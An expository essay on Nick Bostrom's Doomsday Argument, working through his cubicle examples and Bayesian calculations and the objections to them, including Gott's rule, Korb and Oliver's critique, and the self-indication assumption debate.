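# Nick Bostrom's "A Primer on the Doomsday Argument" and the objections to it

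## The essay and its argument in three steps

The Doomsday argument uses probabilistic reasoning to estimate how long humankind will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, which is their position in the order of all human births. People alive today would be among the very first humans if humankind goes on to settle the galaxy, but somewhere in the middle or near the end if it dies out soon. Proponents infer that our birth rank is evidence for the shorter future, and that extinction is therefore more likely to come soon than we would think from ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids.

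The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the argument for general readers in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, an essay of a few pages. According to his list *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle*, the essay came out in volume 7 of the journal *Colloquia Manilana* in 1999, and *The Actuary* (March 2001) and the website ephilosopher.com (2001) reprinted it. In the same list, he calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason". He later wrote a similar article for the journal *Think*, *The doomsday argument* (2008), which opens in almost the same words.

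### Where the argument came from

The argument originated with Brandon Carter, the astrophysicist who introduced the term "anthropic principle" for the rule that scientists should allow for how their own situation as observers biases what they observe. Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, recalls presenting the argument some forty years earlier, at a Cambridge meeting that Martin Rees had organised, but not publishing it. He had assumed that population had always grown exponentially, doubling about every 35 years. In that case, the number of people who had ever lived would be roughly the number now alive, and a future with a similar number of people would end within a few generations. He then learned from United Nations estimates that the doubling time had been shrinking, so the past held about ten times as many people as the present. The same inference now gave a proportionally larger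 future of something like a hundred billion more births, and no longer implied a catastrophe within a few generations. Carter finds the name "doomsday" melodramatic and attributes it chiefly to the philosopher John Leslie.

Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. In *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, McCutcheon (2018) quotes Leslie's admission that he was "working only from rumours about how Carter was running it", so the version most philosophers discuss is partly Leslie's reconstruction. Leslie defended it in more than a dozen papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996).

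Leslie (1996) summarised the reasoning in *The end is nigh*. Roughly one in ten of all humans so far is alive now, so if the human race ended soon, you and I would have had ordinary places in its history. If it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million would have lived when we did. He reported that the argument had raised his own estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%.

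Several other people arrived at the idea independently. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that does not explicitly use prior probabilities. In his chapter, Bostrom also credits Stephen Barr, Saar Wilf and the physicist H. B. Nielsen, whose paper dates from 1981, though Nielsen may have been influenced by Tipler.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' theorem

A prior probability is the probability you give a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior probability is the one you should give it afterwards. To get from the prior to the posterior, you need the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Likelihoods and posteriors are easy to confuse here, and in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) carefully separate them. The likelihood is the chance that we would find ourselves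 alive now, given that the human race ends soon. People want to know the posterior, which is the chance that the race ends soon, given that we find ourselves alive now.

Bayes' theorem connects the two. For a pair of rival hypotheses it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood on the first hypothesis ÷ likelihood on the second)

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates the theorem with two urns. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. The first chance is 100,000 times the second, so even odds become 100,000 to 1, and you should be about 99.999% sure that the left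 urn holds ten balls.

The urn case is ordinary statistics. Treating a person's place among all people like a ball drawn from the urn needs an argument, because people aren't drawn from an urn. Bostrom uses the essay's first two steps to make this substitution seem natural.

### Step I: blue and red cubicles

In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a universe of a hundred cubicles with one person in each. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. Everybody knows this, and each person has to guess the colour of her own cubicle from the inside. Since 90% of people are in blue cubicles and she has no other relevant information, it seems she should be 90% confident that hers is blue.

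Bostrom calls the idea behind this answer the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It says that each person should reason as if she had been randomly selected from all observers. The group she is imagined to be selected from is called the reference class. In the cubicle example, the reference class is clearly the hundred occupants.

Bostrom defends the assumption with a bet. If all hundred people follow it and bet on blue, ninety of them win. If they reject it, treat the two colours as equally likely and toss a coin to decide, about fifty win. He concludes that accepting the assumption seems rational "at least in this case". The qualification is fair, because everyone in Step I knows how many people there are, which makes it easy to count the winners under each policy, whereas in Step II they have to guess the number of people.

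### Step II: a coin decides how many people there are

The cubicles are now numbered 1 to 100 on the outside. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person is created in every cubicle, and if it lands tails, only cubicles 1 to 10 are filled. You find yourself in a cubicle, without having seen its number or how the coin landed. Bostrom says the probability that there are only ten people is 50%, because the coin was fair and you have no other relevant information.

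Then you open the door and see that you are in cubicle 7. By the self-sampling assumption, the probability of being in that cubicle is 1/100 if there are a hundred people and 1/10 if there are ten. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(tails, given cubicle 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 10/11, or about 91%

Bostrom uses the less specific fact that your number is between 1 and 10. This has probability 1 if the coin lands tails and 1/10 if it lands heads. The ratio is again ten, so the answer is the same.

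Even an unremarkable low number is evidence about the coin, because you might instead have seen a number above 10, which would have proved heads. The chance of that was 45%. In the other 55% of cases you see a number of 10 or below, and the probability of heads drops to 1/11. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 50%, which is where you began. If you stayed at 50% after a low number, the average would be 72.5%, and you could predict before opening the door that your confidence in heads would on average go up. In 1996 Bostrom had made the general point that it is inconsistent to hold that evidence about one's rank could lower the probability of a small population but never raise it.

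This establishes the direction of the shift, but it assumes rather than shows that you should give tails 50% when all you know is that you exist in one of the cubicles.

### Step III: from cubicles to birth ranks

Bostrom now replaces the coin's two outcomes with two hypotheses about humankind. Under Doom Soon, humans die out within the next century, after a total of 200 billion have lived. Under Doom Late, they survive, colonise the galaxy and reach a total of 200 trillion. He considers only these two for simplicity, and notes that using more hypotheses would change the figures but not the principle.

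The empirical prior is an estimate of the probability of Doom Soon, based on known threats to human survival and made before considering birth rank. Bostrom mentions nuclear and biological war, a meteorite, a runaway greenhouse effect, self-replicating nanomachines and a physics experiment that destabilises the vacuum. For illustration, he sets the prior at 5%. Your birth rank, which he gives as about 60 billion, corresponds to the cubicle number.

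| | Step II | Step III |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 10 people (tails) | 200 billion (Doom Soon) |
| Larger population | 100 people (heads) | 200 trillion (Doom Late) |
| Prior for the smaller population | 50% | 5% |
| What you learn | You are in cubicle 7 | Your birth rank is about 60 billion |
| Ratio of likelihoods | 10 | 1,000 |
| Posterior for the smaller population | about 91% | about 98% |

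In the essay, Bostrom writes only that the posterior probability of Doom Soon will be "very close to one". He gives the figure in his chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, using the same numbers. The prior odds of Doom Soon to Doom Late are 5 to 95. Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable on Doom Soon, because the total number of humans is a thousand times smaller. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 5,000 to 95, or a probability of about 98% (5,000 ÷ 5,095).

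The move from 5% to 98% is the probability shift. Its strength depends on the ratio between the two totals, but the final probability also depends on the prior. A prior of one in a thousand for Doom Soon would rise to about even odds, while a prior of one in a million would rise only to about one in a thousand, so someone who started there could still expect a long future. As Bostrom notes in the chapter, Leslie stressed that the argument supports a shift but does not by itself show that doom is near.

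A total of 200 billion people fits poorly with extinction within a century. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* projects about 1.76 billion births between 2022 and 2035, or some 135 million a year. At that rate, a century would add fewer than 14 billion people to Bostrom's 60 billion, for a total of roughly 75 billion. Using this smaller total doesn't weaken the argument, because it raises the ratio to about 2,700 and the posterior to just over 99%.

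### Why the exact birth rank does not matter

The calculation gives the same result for any rank up to 200 billion, not just 60 billion. The probability of having any particular rank in that range is 1 in 200 billion on Doom Soon and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom Late, so the ratio is always 1,000. Kopf and colleagues derive a general rule, in which you divide the prior probability of each possible total N by N, discard every total smaller than your own rank, and rescale what is left so that it adds up to one.

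Estimates of past births differ widely. The Population Reference Bureau estimates about 117 billion as of 2022, nearly double Bostrom's figure. Its demographers assumed 80 births a year per 1,000 people up to the year 1, because they believed life expectancy at birth averaged only about ten years for most of human history. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates 66 billion, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion. Its author found no documented population that had sustained a life expectancy as low as the Bureau assumes, and used 24 years for farming peoples. The disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between Doom Soon and Doom Late, since ranks of 60, 66 and 117 billion all give Doom Soon a 98% probability.

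The number of past births would matter for other pairs of hypotheses. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, gives the totals in Bostrom's 2008 article as 100 billion and 100 trillion. If 117 billion people have already been born, the 100 billion hypothesis is false. If the count is 66 billion, the calculation still works as before. Past births also matter in forecasts like Gott's, which scale the future directly from the past. Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, bases such a forecast on the figure of 117 billion.

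### Objections and loopholes in the essay

Bostrom names no critics in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. He observes that many people think they know what is wrong with the argument as soon as they hear it, but that their objections tend to contradict one another and often rest on a simple misunderstanding. He advises readers to consult the literature before trusting their own refutation. The contradictions are only limited evidence against the objections, because when two objections contradict each other, at least one must be mistaken but the other may still be right.

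He then lists five "loopholes", or alternative interpretations of what the argument shows:

- **Extraterrestrials.** If there are many alien civilisations, and the self-sampling assumption covers all intelligent beings, a second probability shift exactly cancels the first.
- **Infinitely many humans.** It is unclear how to apply the self-sampling assumption to an infinite population.
- **Posthumans.** Humans may evolve within a century or two into a vastly more advanced species, and it is unclear whether its members would fall into our reference class.
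- **Falling population.** If human numbers drop dramatically, it will take much longer before enough people have been born to make our birth rank look surprisingly low.
- **A relativized reference class.** It may be that not all observers, nor even all humans, belong to the same reference class. Bostrom adds that the justification for this would have to come from a general theory of observational selection effects, the biases that arise because evidence always requires an observer in a position to have it.

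## Objections about evidence and prior probabilities, and forecasts of extinction

Most people who reject the Doomsday argument accept Bayes' theorem but object to the inputs the argument uses. One of the first objections they raise is that an early human who reasoned the same way would have underestimated humanity's future by millennia. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* calls this the caveman objection.

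Bostrom agrees that the argument would have misled such a person. In his *FAQ*, he replies that the earliest humans were in a highly atypical position, and that probabilistic reasoning fails in such positions. He judges the method by how well it works for everyone who uses it. If all humans who ever live guess that they are not among the first tenth, nine in ten of them will be right, however many humans there are in total.

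The failures we know about are also a biased sample, because nobody can confirm a correct guess until humankind has ended. With 60 billion people born so far, we already know that at least the first 6 billion were in the first tenth and guessed wrongly.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, similarly point out that any statistical method will give misleading answers on some unlucky data, and that finding such data does not refute the method. The unlucky data are usually hypothetical, but in the Doomsday Argument real people have them, because somebody has to be born early.

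Korb and Oliver argued in *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument* (*Mind*, 1998) that the method does badly even when we count everyone. They proposed that a good method of inference should give more guidance than a coin flip. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be at most twice her own birth rank. Persons 1 to 499 are wrong and persons 500 to 1,000 are right, which makes 501 right predictions and 499 wrong ones. Korb and Oliver called this "a lousy track record".

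In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, a draft of his 1999 reply in *Mind*, Bostrom points out that Korb and Oliver chose the boldest prediction that a believer would accept at even odds. A prediction made with 50% confidence should come true about half the time, so the score is what the method should produce. More cautious predictions do better. If each person predicts that the total will be at most three times her own rank, 667 of the 1,000 are right, and at thirty times, 967 are. Korb and Oliver answered that the advantage over guessing shrinks further in a larger population. This is true of the even-odds prediction, but it isn't a flaw, because that prediction is only meant to be right about half the time.

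### Would the argument predict your own death?

Another of their objections applies the argument to a single life. Suppose you number the minutes from the moment you learn that the argument might apply to your own lifespan. You are now in minute one, so it seems you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. The mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye had noticed the problem earlier. It is also known as the baby paradox, in which a precocious one-year-old concludes that she will almost certainly die before 40.

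Bostrom's first answer is that the objection leaves out the prior. A healthy reader's chance of dying in the next half-hour is so small that even a considerable probability shift should not make her expect it. This is correct but helps less than it seems to, because the shift can still make her probability of dying absurdly high. Suppose her risk of death is one in a thousand per year, or about one in 17.5 million per half-hour. If she has thirty minutes left to live, she is nearly 900,000 times more likely to be in the first of her remaining minutes than if she has fifty years left, or about 26 million minutes. Her probability of dying within the half-hour therefore rises to about 5%.

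His reply therefore depends mostly on his other two answers. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, chapter 7 of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom objects that Korb and Oliver assume, without defending it, a very narrow reference class that includes only the moments when someone is aware of the argument. He adds that we know roughly how long other people live, and that this knowledge cancels the shift. These answers deal with the paradox, but they make the argument's force depend on which other beings exist and which of them belong in the reference class.

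### One observation and many possible totals

Korb and Oliver also called a sample of one "catastrophically" small. They argued that the prior will dominate the result unless we artificially limit ourselves to two hypotheses. Bostrom shows that this is not true in general, because a single observation can overturn almost any prior. Someone who learned that her birth rank was 200 billion would rule out every smaller total for the number of humans who will ever be born.

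Our own observation is less decisive. Under Kopf and colleagues' rule of dividing each total's prior probability by that total, a rank of 60 billion rules out only totals below 60 billion. Brewer and colleagues derive the same rule differently and describe it as only a mild penalty on very large totals, which a strong prior can outweigh. The size of the penalty depends on the totals compared, and is a factor of 1,000 between the essay's two hypotheses but only a factor of two between 100 billion and 200 billion.

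Their most important objection is that we can make the expected end of humankind as remote as we like by considering more hypotheses. They gave equal prior probability to every total from 1 billion to 2,048 billion, in steps of a billion, and assumed a birth rank of 60 billion. That leaves 1,989 possible totals, of which 141 are 200 billion or fewer, so the chance of a total that small is about 7% before applying the rule and about 34% after.

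The expected total falls from 1,054 billion to 562 billion, a reduction of 47%. Bostrom gives the reduction as 43%, but he compares 994 billion, the expected number of future people, with an expected total that includes past people.

So the shift still occurs when there are many hypotheses, but the final probability varies enormously with the prior. The table below gives calculations for a birth rank of 60 billion. The last row uses a range that Schwarz suggested.

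| Prior over the total number of humans | Chance of 200 billion or fewer, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's two totals, with 5% on the smaller | 5% | 98% |
| Uniform up to 2,048 billion | 7% | 34% |
| Uniform up to 200 trillion | 0.07% | 15% |
| Uniform up to 10^100 | practically zero | 0.6% |

*Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* replies that if widening the range of hypotheses legitimately removed the alarm, it would work against every forecast of danger. People who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by thinking of more ways for history to continue. The paper also argues that a uniform prior is implausible. Bostrom thinks a total between 100 billion and 500 billion humans is far more probable than one between 10^20 and 10^20 plus 500 billion, although the two ranges are about equally wide.

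Both replies are sound, but in making them Bostrom concedes that believers and sceptics must start from the same prior, based on an ordinary assessment of threats, and that the argument does not determine how likely early extinction is. He notes that even Leslie, who strongly believed in the argument, gave humankind a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy.

An alarming result requires a prior that puts substantial weight on small totals and most of the rest on enormous ones. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom says he holds roughly this view. He expects molecular nanotechnology to arrive within a century and either destroy humankind or lead to large-scale space colonisation, which would make extinction much harder. People who doubt this technological forecast can accept the rest of his reasoning and still reach a probability far below 98%.

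### What else we know about ourselves

Schwarz, a philosopher who wrote about the argument on his blog in 2024, thinks the usual presentation with two hypotheses obscures the interesting question. If we start with his uniform prior over totals up to 10^100, the argument makes a total of exactly 100 billion humans about as probable as a total somewhere between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000. Each small total is more probable than each large one, but there are so many large ones that we are probably among the first half of all humans. He sees no obvious reason to find this disturbing.

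Schwarz's second complaint is that we know much more than our birth rank. Suppose a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days and now numbers 100 million. You would expect the growth to continue for a while, and would not treat all future sizes as equally likely. Human population growth is likewise evidence for a larger total. But we also have reason to think the growth will end, and he finds it very hard to say what all the evidence together supports.

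Bostrom had already answered a cruder form of this complaint, that you can't reason as if you were a random sample when you know a lot about yourself. He argues that a ball drawn from an urn is still a random draw after you have read its number, and that examining its molecules would not change that. Korb and Oliver objected that our genes fix our place in the order of births, since nobody's DNA could exist before their ancestors' DNA. Bostrom replies that this only gives us another way to work out our birth rank.

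Bostrom borrows a case from Leslie, in which someone plans to raise three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which batch was female. If everyone bets that the large batch is of their own sex, 5,000 win and three lose. Refusing to bet this way on the grounds that your genes made you female would mean giving up a good method.

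This reply works only for facts that have no bearing on the total number of humans. Bostrom agrees that relevant evidence, such as population trends, must count. He and Schwarz therefore disagree less about the principle than about whether anyone can state a prior precise enough to give the argument a definite result.

A harder problem is whether the likelihoods are right for someone who has always known roughly when she lives. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that amnesia has made you forget your birth rank, and that a reliable person tells you the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. It then seems reasonable to treat every rank as equally likely on each hypothesis, and to update when you relearn your own.

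To persuade a sceptic, though, this imagined state must include all the evidence behind her prior but no clue to her rank. These requirements are hard to meet together, because someone who knows that nuclear weapons exist also knows a good deal about when she lives. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom admits that it is unclear whether anyone can conceive of a suitable situation, and calls this a loose end to which doubters "may gladly cling".

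The difficulty is easier to see in cases with a well-established prior. Schwarz imagines a device that will either destroy humankind or ensure its survival for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The two outcomes seem equally likely, so there is no dispute about the prior or the number of hypotheses. Yet by the Doomsday Argument's reasoning, we should be almost certain, given our early birth rank, that the digit has the fatal parity.

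Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, describes an asteroid that astronomers give a 50% chance of hitting the Earth within days and killing everyone. If the Doomsday Argument changes that figure, it overrides good measurements, and if it does not, it is irrelevant. Northcott thinks the argument would lower the figure, because it makes such an early end improbable. The Carter–Leslie calculation would instead raise it, from 50% to about 77% if the alternative to extinction now is a total of 200 billion humans. The dilemma holds whether the figure rises or falls, and Northcott concludes that the argument could be of interest only where the ordinary estimate is uncertain. Bostrom's replies about priors do not answer this objection, since the prior is not in question.

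### Gott's rule

Gott's version does produce a forecast, because it doesn't use an explicit prior. He assumes that if nothing is special about the moment you observe something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of the lifetime has passed, which means that the thing will last for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has.

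Applying Gott's rule to humankind requires counting births instead of years, because far more people live in populous times than in sparsely populated ones. *The Doomsday Argument* applies the rule to 60 billion past births and gets a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. Gott put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion.

The rule has had some successes. According to Scientific American, Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.67 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he predicted how long 44 New York stage shows would run, and all 37 that had closed by 2001 did so within his limits. In these cases he used little information beyond the age of the wall or show.

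Bostrom's main objection to Gott's rule is that we often know more about a thing than its age. If you belong to a group that has loaded a truck with explosives to destroy Stonehenge tonight, you should not use Stonehenge's age to predict how long it will last. We likewise have evidence about threats to humankind, which Gott's rule does not take into account. The rule also leaves out that you may be more likely to come across something while it still exists if it lasts a long time.

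Gott's figures agree with Bayes' theorem for one particular prior, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of totals. A total between 60 billion and 600 billion is then as likely beforehand as one between 600 billion and 6 trillion. Leaving the prior out of the calculation therefore amounts to choosing this one, and someone with evidence about actual threats has no reason to accept it.

### Turning births into years

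Bischoff reported a similar estimate in *Scientific American* in June 2026, which gives humans at most another 17,100 years with 95% certainty. The calculation assumes a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all humans. With 117 billion people born so far, the total is then at most 2.34 trillion, which leaves about 2.22 trillion future births. At 130 million births a year, these would take 17,100 years. With Bostrom's figure of 60 billion past births, the limit is about 8,800 years.

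Whether we measure our past in years or in births makes an even larger difference. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, reports that Gott also applied his rule to our species' age of about 200,000 years, and got a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. His interval for future births, converted to time at today's rate of about 132 million births a year, runs from roughly 12 to 17,700 years.

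Today's birth rate need not last, either. In a stable population, the number of births a year is the population divided by the average lifespan. Bostrom's chapter considers 12 billion people who live for 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. Gott's rule gives a 75% chance of at most 180 billion future births, and these would take 1,200 years. The same number of births lasts much longer if the population is smaller or people live longer:

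| Population | Average lifespan | Births a year | Time for 180 billion births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 80 years | 150 million | 1,200 years |
| 1 billion | 80 years | 12.5 million | 14,400 years |
| 100 million | 80 years | 1.25 million | 144,000 years |
| 100 million | 1,000 years | 100,000 | 1.8 million years |

Predicting how many years remain before extinction thus also requires a demographic forecast, which birth rank cannot provide. The Carter–Leslie version requires this forecast in addition to its prior.

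### Whether reducing threats still helps

In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom denies that the argument makes efforts to prevent extinction pointless. Preventing the misuse of nanotechnology, for example, would lower the prior probability of Doom Soon and therefore the posterior probability. He suggests that the argument could make such work seem more urgent. Gott's version doesn't use a prior probability, and Bostrom notes in the *FAQ* that it leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing we do can improve our chances.

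Suppose, using the essay's own numbers, that such work leads to new safeguards that halve the prior probability of Doom Soon from 5% to 2.5%. The prior odds are then 25 to 975, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a posterior probability of about 96%, down from 98%. The chance of Doom Late roughly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.8%, but extinction within the century is still much more likely.

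The gain is also slightly smaller than it would be if the argument were wrong. Halving a 5% risk adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a long future without the probability shift, but only 1.9 with it. Since the same safeguards achieve no more with the shift than without it in this example, the case for greater urgency depends on the danger being larger than we thought.

Larger reductions in the prior have a much greater effect:

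| Prior of Doom Soon | Posterior of Doom Soon |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 2.5% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

Someone who accepts the argument and starts with a 5% prior risk of extinction would have to cut that risk to 0.1% to bring the posterior down to 50%. Halving the prior from 0.1% to 0.05% would lower the posterior to 33%.

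## Whether existing is itself evidence for a large population

In Step II of Bostrom's essay, you know that you are in some cubicle before you see its number, but nobody is ever ignorant of her birth rank in that way. The Doomsday argument's result therefore depends on what someone should believe in a state of ignorance that no one has been in.

Bostrom's essay starts from the empirical prior of 5% for Doom Soon. On the rival view, you should start much lower, because far more people exist under Doom Late, which makes your existence more likely. Learning your birth rank then only raises the probability back to 5%.

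We may have to update on a fact even if we were never ignorant of it. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a man who draws ball 7 from an urn holding either ten balls or a million, and who insists that the two possibilities are still equally likely. If he agrees that, before looking, he would have given number 7 a one in ten chance with ten balls in the urn and a one in a million chance with a million, he has to update, even if he looked at the ball at once.

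Bostrom tries to find a similar question for someone who doubts the Doomsday argument. Suppose scientists establish that humans are either the only intelligent species or one of a million similar ones. If there are a million, the doubter doesn't know her place in the order of all intelligent beings, so she might agree to treat every position as equally likely. Then new evidence shows that humans are alone, which makes her position about 60 billionth. This seems to commit her to the probability shift. Bostrom rejects the reasoning because she knew throughout that she was about the 60 billionth human, so she never had to treat all positions within her own species as equally likely.

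### If there are other civilizations

One case does allow a definite calculation. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom supposes you know that the universe contains a million small civilizations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. You do not know which kind ours is. With the essay's 5% prior for being small, and reasoning as a random sample of everyone in all these civilizations, you get:

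| What you take into account | Odds of small to large | Probability that we are small |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about threats | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| You are human | 5 to 95,000 | 0.005% |
| You are among the first 200 billion humans | 5,000 to 95,000 | 5% |

Being human is evidence that humankind is large, because humans make up a thousand times more of the total population if their civilization is large. Being early is equally strong evidence that humankind is small. The standard argument leaves out the evidence from being human (the middle row), so it gives a 98% probability that humankind is small.

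It breaks what Bostrom calls the no-outsider requirement, the rule that you must not leave out beings who belong in the reference class. He relied on the same rule when he denied that the Doomsday Argument predicts your own death, since other people's lifespans are known. Leslie rejects the requirement.

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* mentions this cancellation in a single sentence and doesn't say that it requires knowing what proportion of civilizations are small. If you don't know, being early is evidence about that proportion. When half of all civilizations are small, about one person in 500 is among the first 200 billion of their species. When 99% are small, about one in 11 is. Finding yourself early therefore favours 99% over half by about 45 to 1, and if most civilizations end early, ours probably will too.

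*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calculates the size of the remaining shift. In every row below, the chance that a given civilization is small starts at 50%, but the rows differ in how opinion is spread over the possible proportions of small civilizations. The top and bottom rows are the limiting cases.

| Prior opinion about the proportion of small civilizations | Chance that ours is small, after learning that we are early |
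|---|---|
| Exactly half | 50% |
| Probably near half | 66% |
| Any proportion equally likely | 86% |
| Probably near none or near all | 97% |
| Either none or all | 99.9% |

We have no data on any other civilization, so the top row does not describe us. The extraterrestrial loophole weakens the argument, but how much depends on how much we think the fates of different civilizations have in common.

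The physicist Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on aliens too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom replies that the aliens affect only the probability we should assign to a disaster, not its physical chance, and that beliefs about distant things often bear rationally on beliefs about nearby ones. This removes the suggestion of a mysterious force, but we would still need to know how many observers exist elsewhere in the universe to estimate the risk of a nuclear war.

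### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption (SIA) can produce the same cancellation without aliens. It says that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. In its usual form, it multiplies the prior probability of each total N by N. Given that total, your birth rank has probability 1/N, so the two factors cancel. With Bostrom's numbers, SIA lowers the odds of Doom Soon from 5 to 95 to 5 to 95,000, and your birth rank raises them back to 5 to 95, as in the table with the million civilizations.

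In the cubicle experiment, SIA implies that before you open the door, you should be 91% confident of heads, the outcome with a hundred people. Seeing the number 7 brings your confidence back to 50%.

Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, first used this idea against the Doomsday argument in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed two years later that the cancellation is exact. Dieks has reservations about SIA. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, the astronomer Ćirković reports that Dieks prefers to say that knowing when you live changes the priors by just enough to cancel the shift. Ćirković thinks this amounts to SIA in different words.

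Bostrom points out that cancelling an unwelcome conclusion is a poor reason to adopt a principle, so Olum tries to give SIA independent support. He imagines a large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them at random, being picked should make you 99% confident of tails. Finding that your room number is ten or lower should then return you to 50%. But if she had promised to include you whatever happened, being picked would not be evidence either way, and a room number of ten or lower should make you 99% confident of heads.

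SIA treats existing like being picked at random, while the Doomsday argument treats it like being promised a place. Olum's main argument is that not everyone could have been promised a place. If the coin lands heads, only ten people take part, so at most nine others could have had the same promise as you. But everyone who exists is supposed to be able to use the Doomsday argument.

Bostrom answers that you are a sample only from the people who actually exist, because nobody else is there to reason. If a messenger picked a possible person at random and then found that the person existed, this would be evidence for a large population, because the messenger could have found otherwise. You could never have discovered that you did not exist. Olum replies that a volunteer in a numbered room couldn't have discovered there that she had not been picked, yet she still learns something. She could, however,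 have discovered it earlier in the waiting room, and people have no such earlier stage before they are born. Whether this difference matters is the central disagreement about SIA, and neither man has an argument that the other must accept.

Olum also points to odd results of rejecting SIA. Suppose ten billion people exist if a coin lands tails, and fewer if it lands heads. Without SIA, your initial probability for heads stays at one half as the heads population falls from a million to a thousand to one, then drops to zero when that population reaches zero. With SIA, the probability falls gradually as the heads population shrinks.

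Olum adapts another case from Bostrom, in which a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and damaging the Earth. We firmly plan to colonise space if it explodes, and not otherwise. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, Doomsday reasoning lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to under 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the light has yet to reach us. Olum considers this absurd enough to refute the argument. With SIA, the chance stays at 90%.

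### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known case against SIA is set in 2100. Physicists have two remaining theories of the universe, which they consider equally plausible. The first implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable.

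Birth rank cannot cancel this preference, because the philosopher doesn't know her position among all observers in the universe. If the physicists ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the first theory, with a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, she would still favour the second by a million to one. Bostrom adds that SIA would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, provided we gave this any finite prior probability.

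Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable. But he suggests that a theory might deserve less prior probability the larger the universe it describes. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so you must trust him less as the promise grows. Lowering the prior probability of enormous universes in a similar way would cancel the advantage the philosopher gives them.

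Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, which is different from preferring theories with little matter or space. They also change the example so that the discount cannot help, by comparing two theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ in the number of observers by a factor of a trillion. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the more crowded universe, loses, and then accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. Olum could extend his discount to the number of observers, but Bostrom and Ćirković note that this would cancel SIA and restore the Doomsday argument.

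This defeats Olum's discount, but he can still agree with the philosopher. The lost bet is weaker evidence against SIA than it looks, because the story stipulates a test result that has only about a one-in-a-million chance if SIA is right.

Defenders have two further answers. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the philosopher can use the Doomsday argument after all. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, explains that the philosopher needs only a feature that the same number of observers would have on both theories, such as living in a particular region of space. That feature is a trillion times rarer among the larger population, so having it cancels the effect of SIA. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, disagrees. According to Mogensen, Bradley's point is that anyone who knows her place would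 be occupied on both theories also knows what matters about her birth rank.

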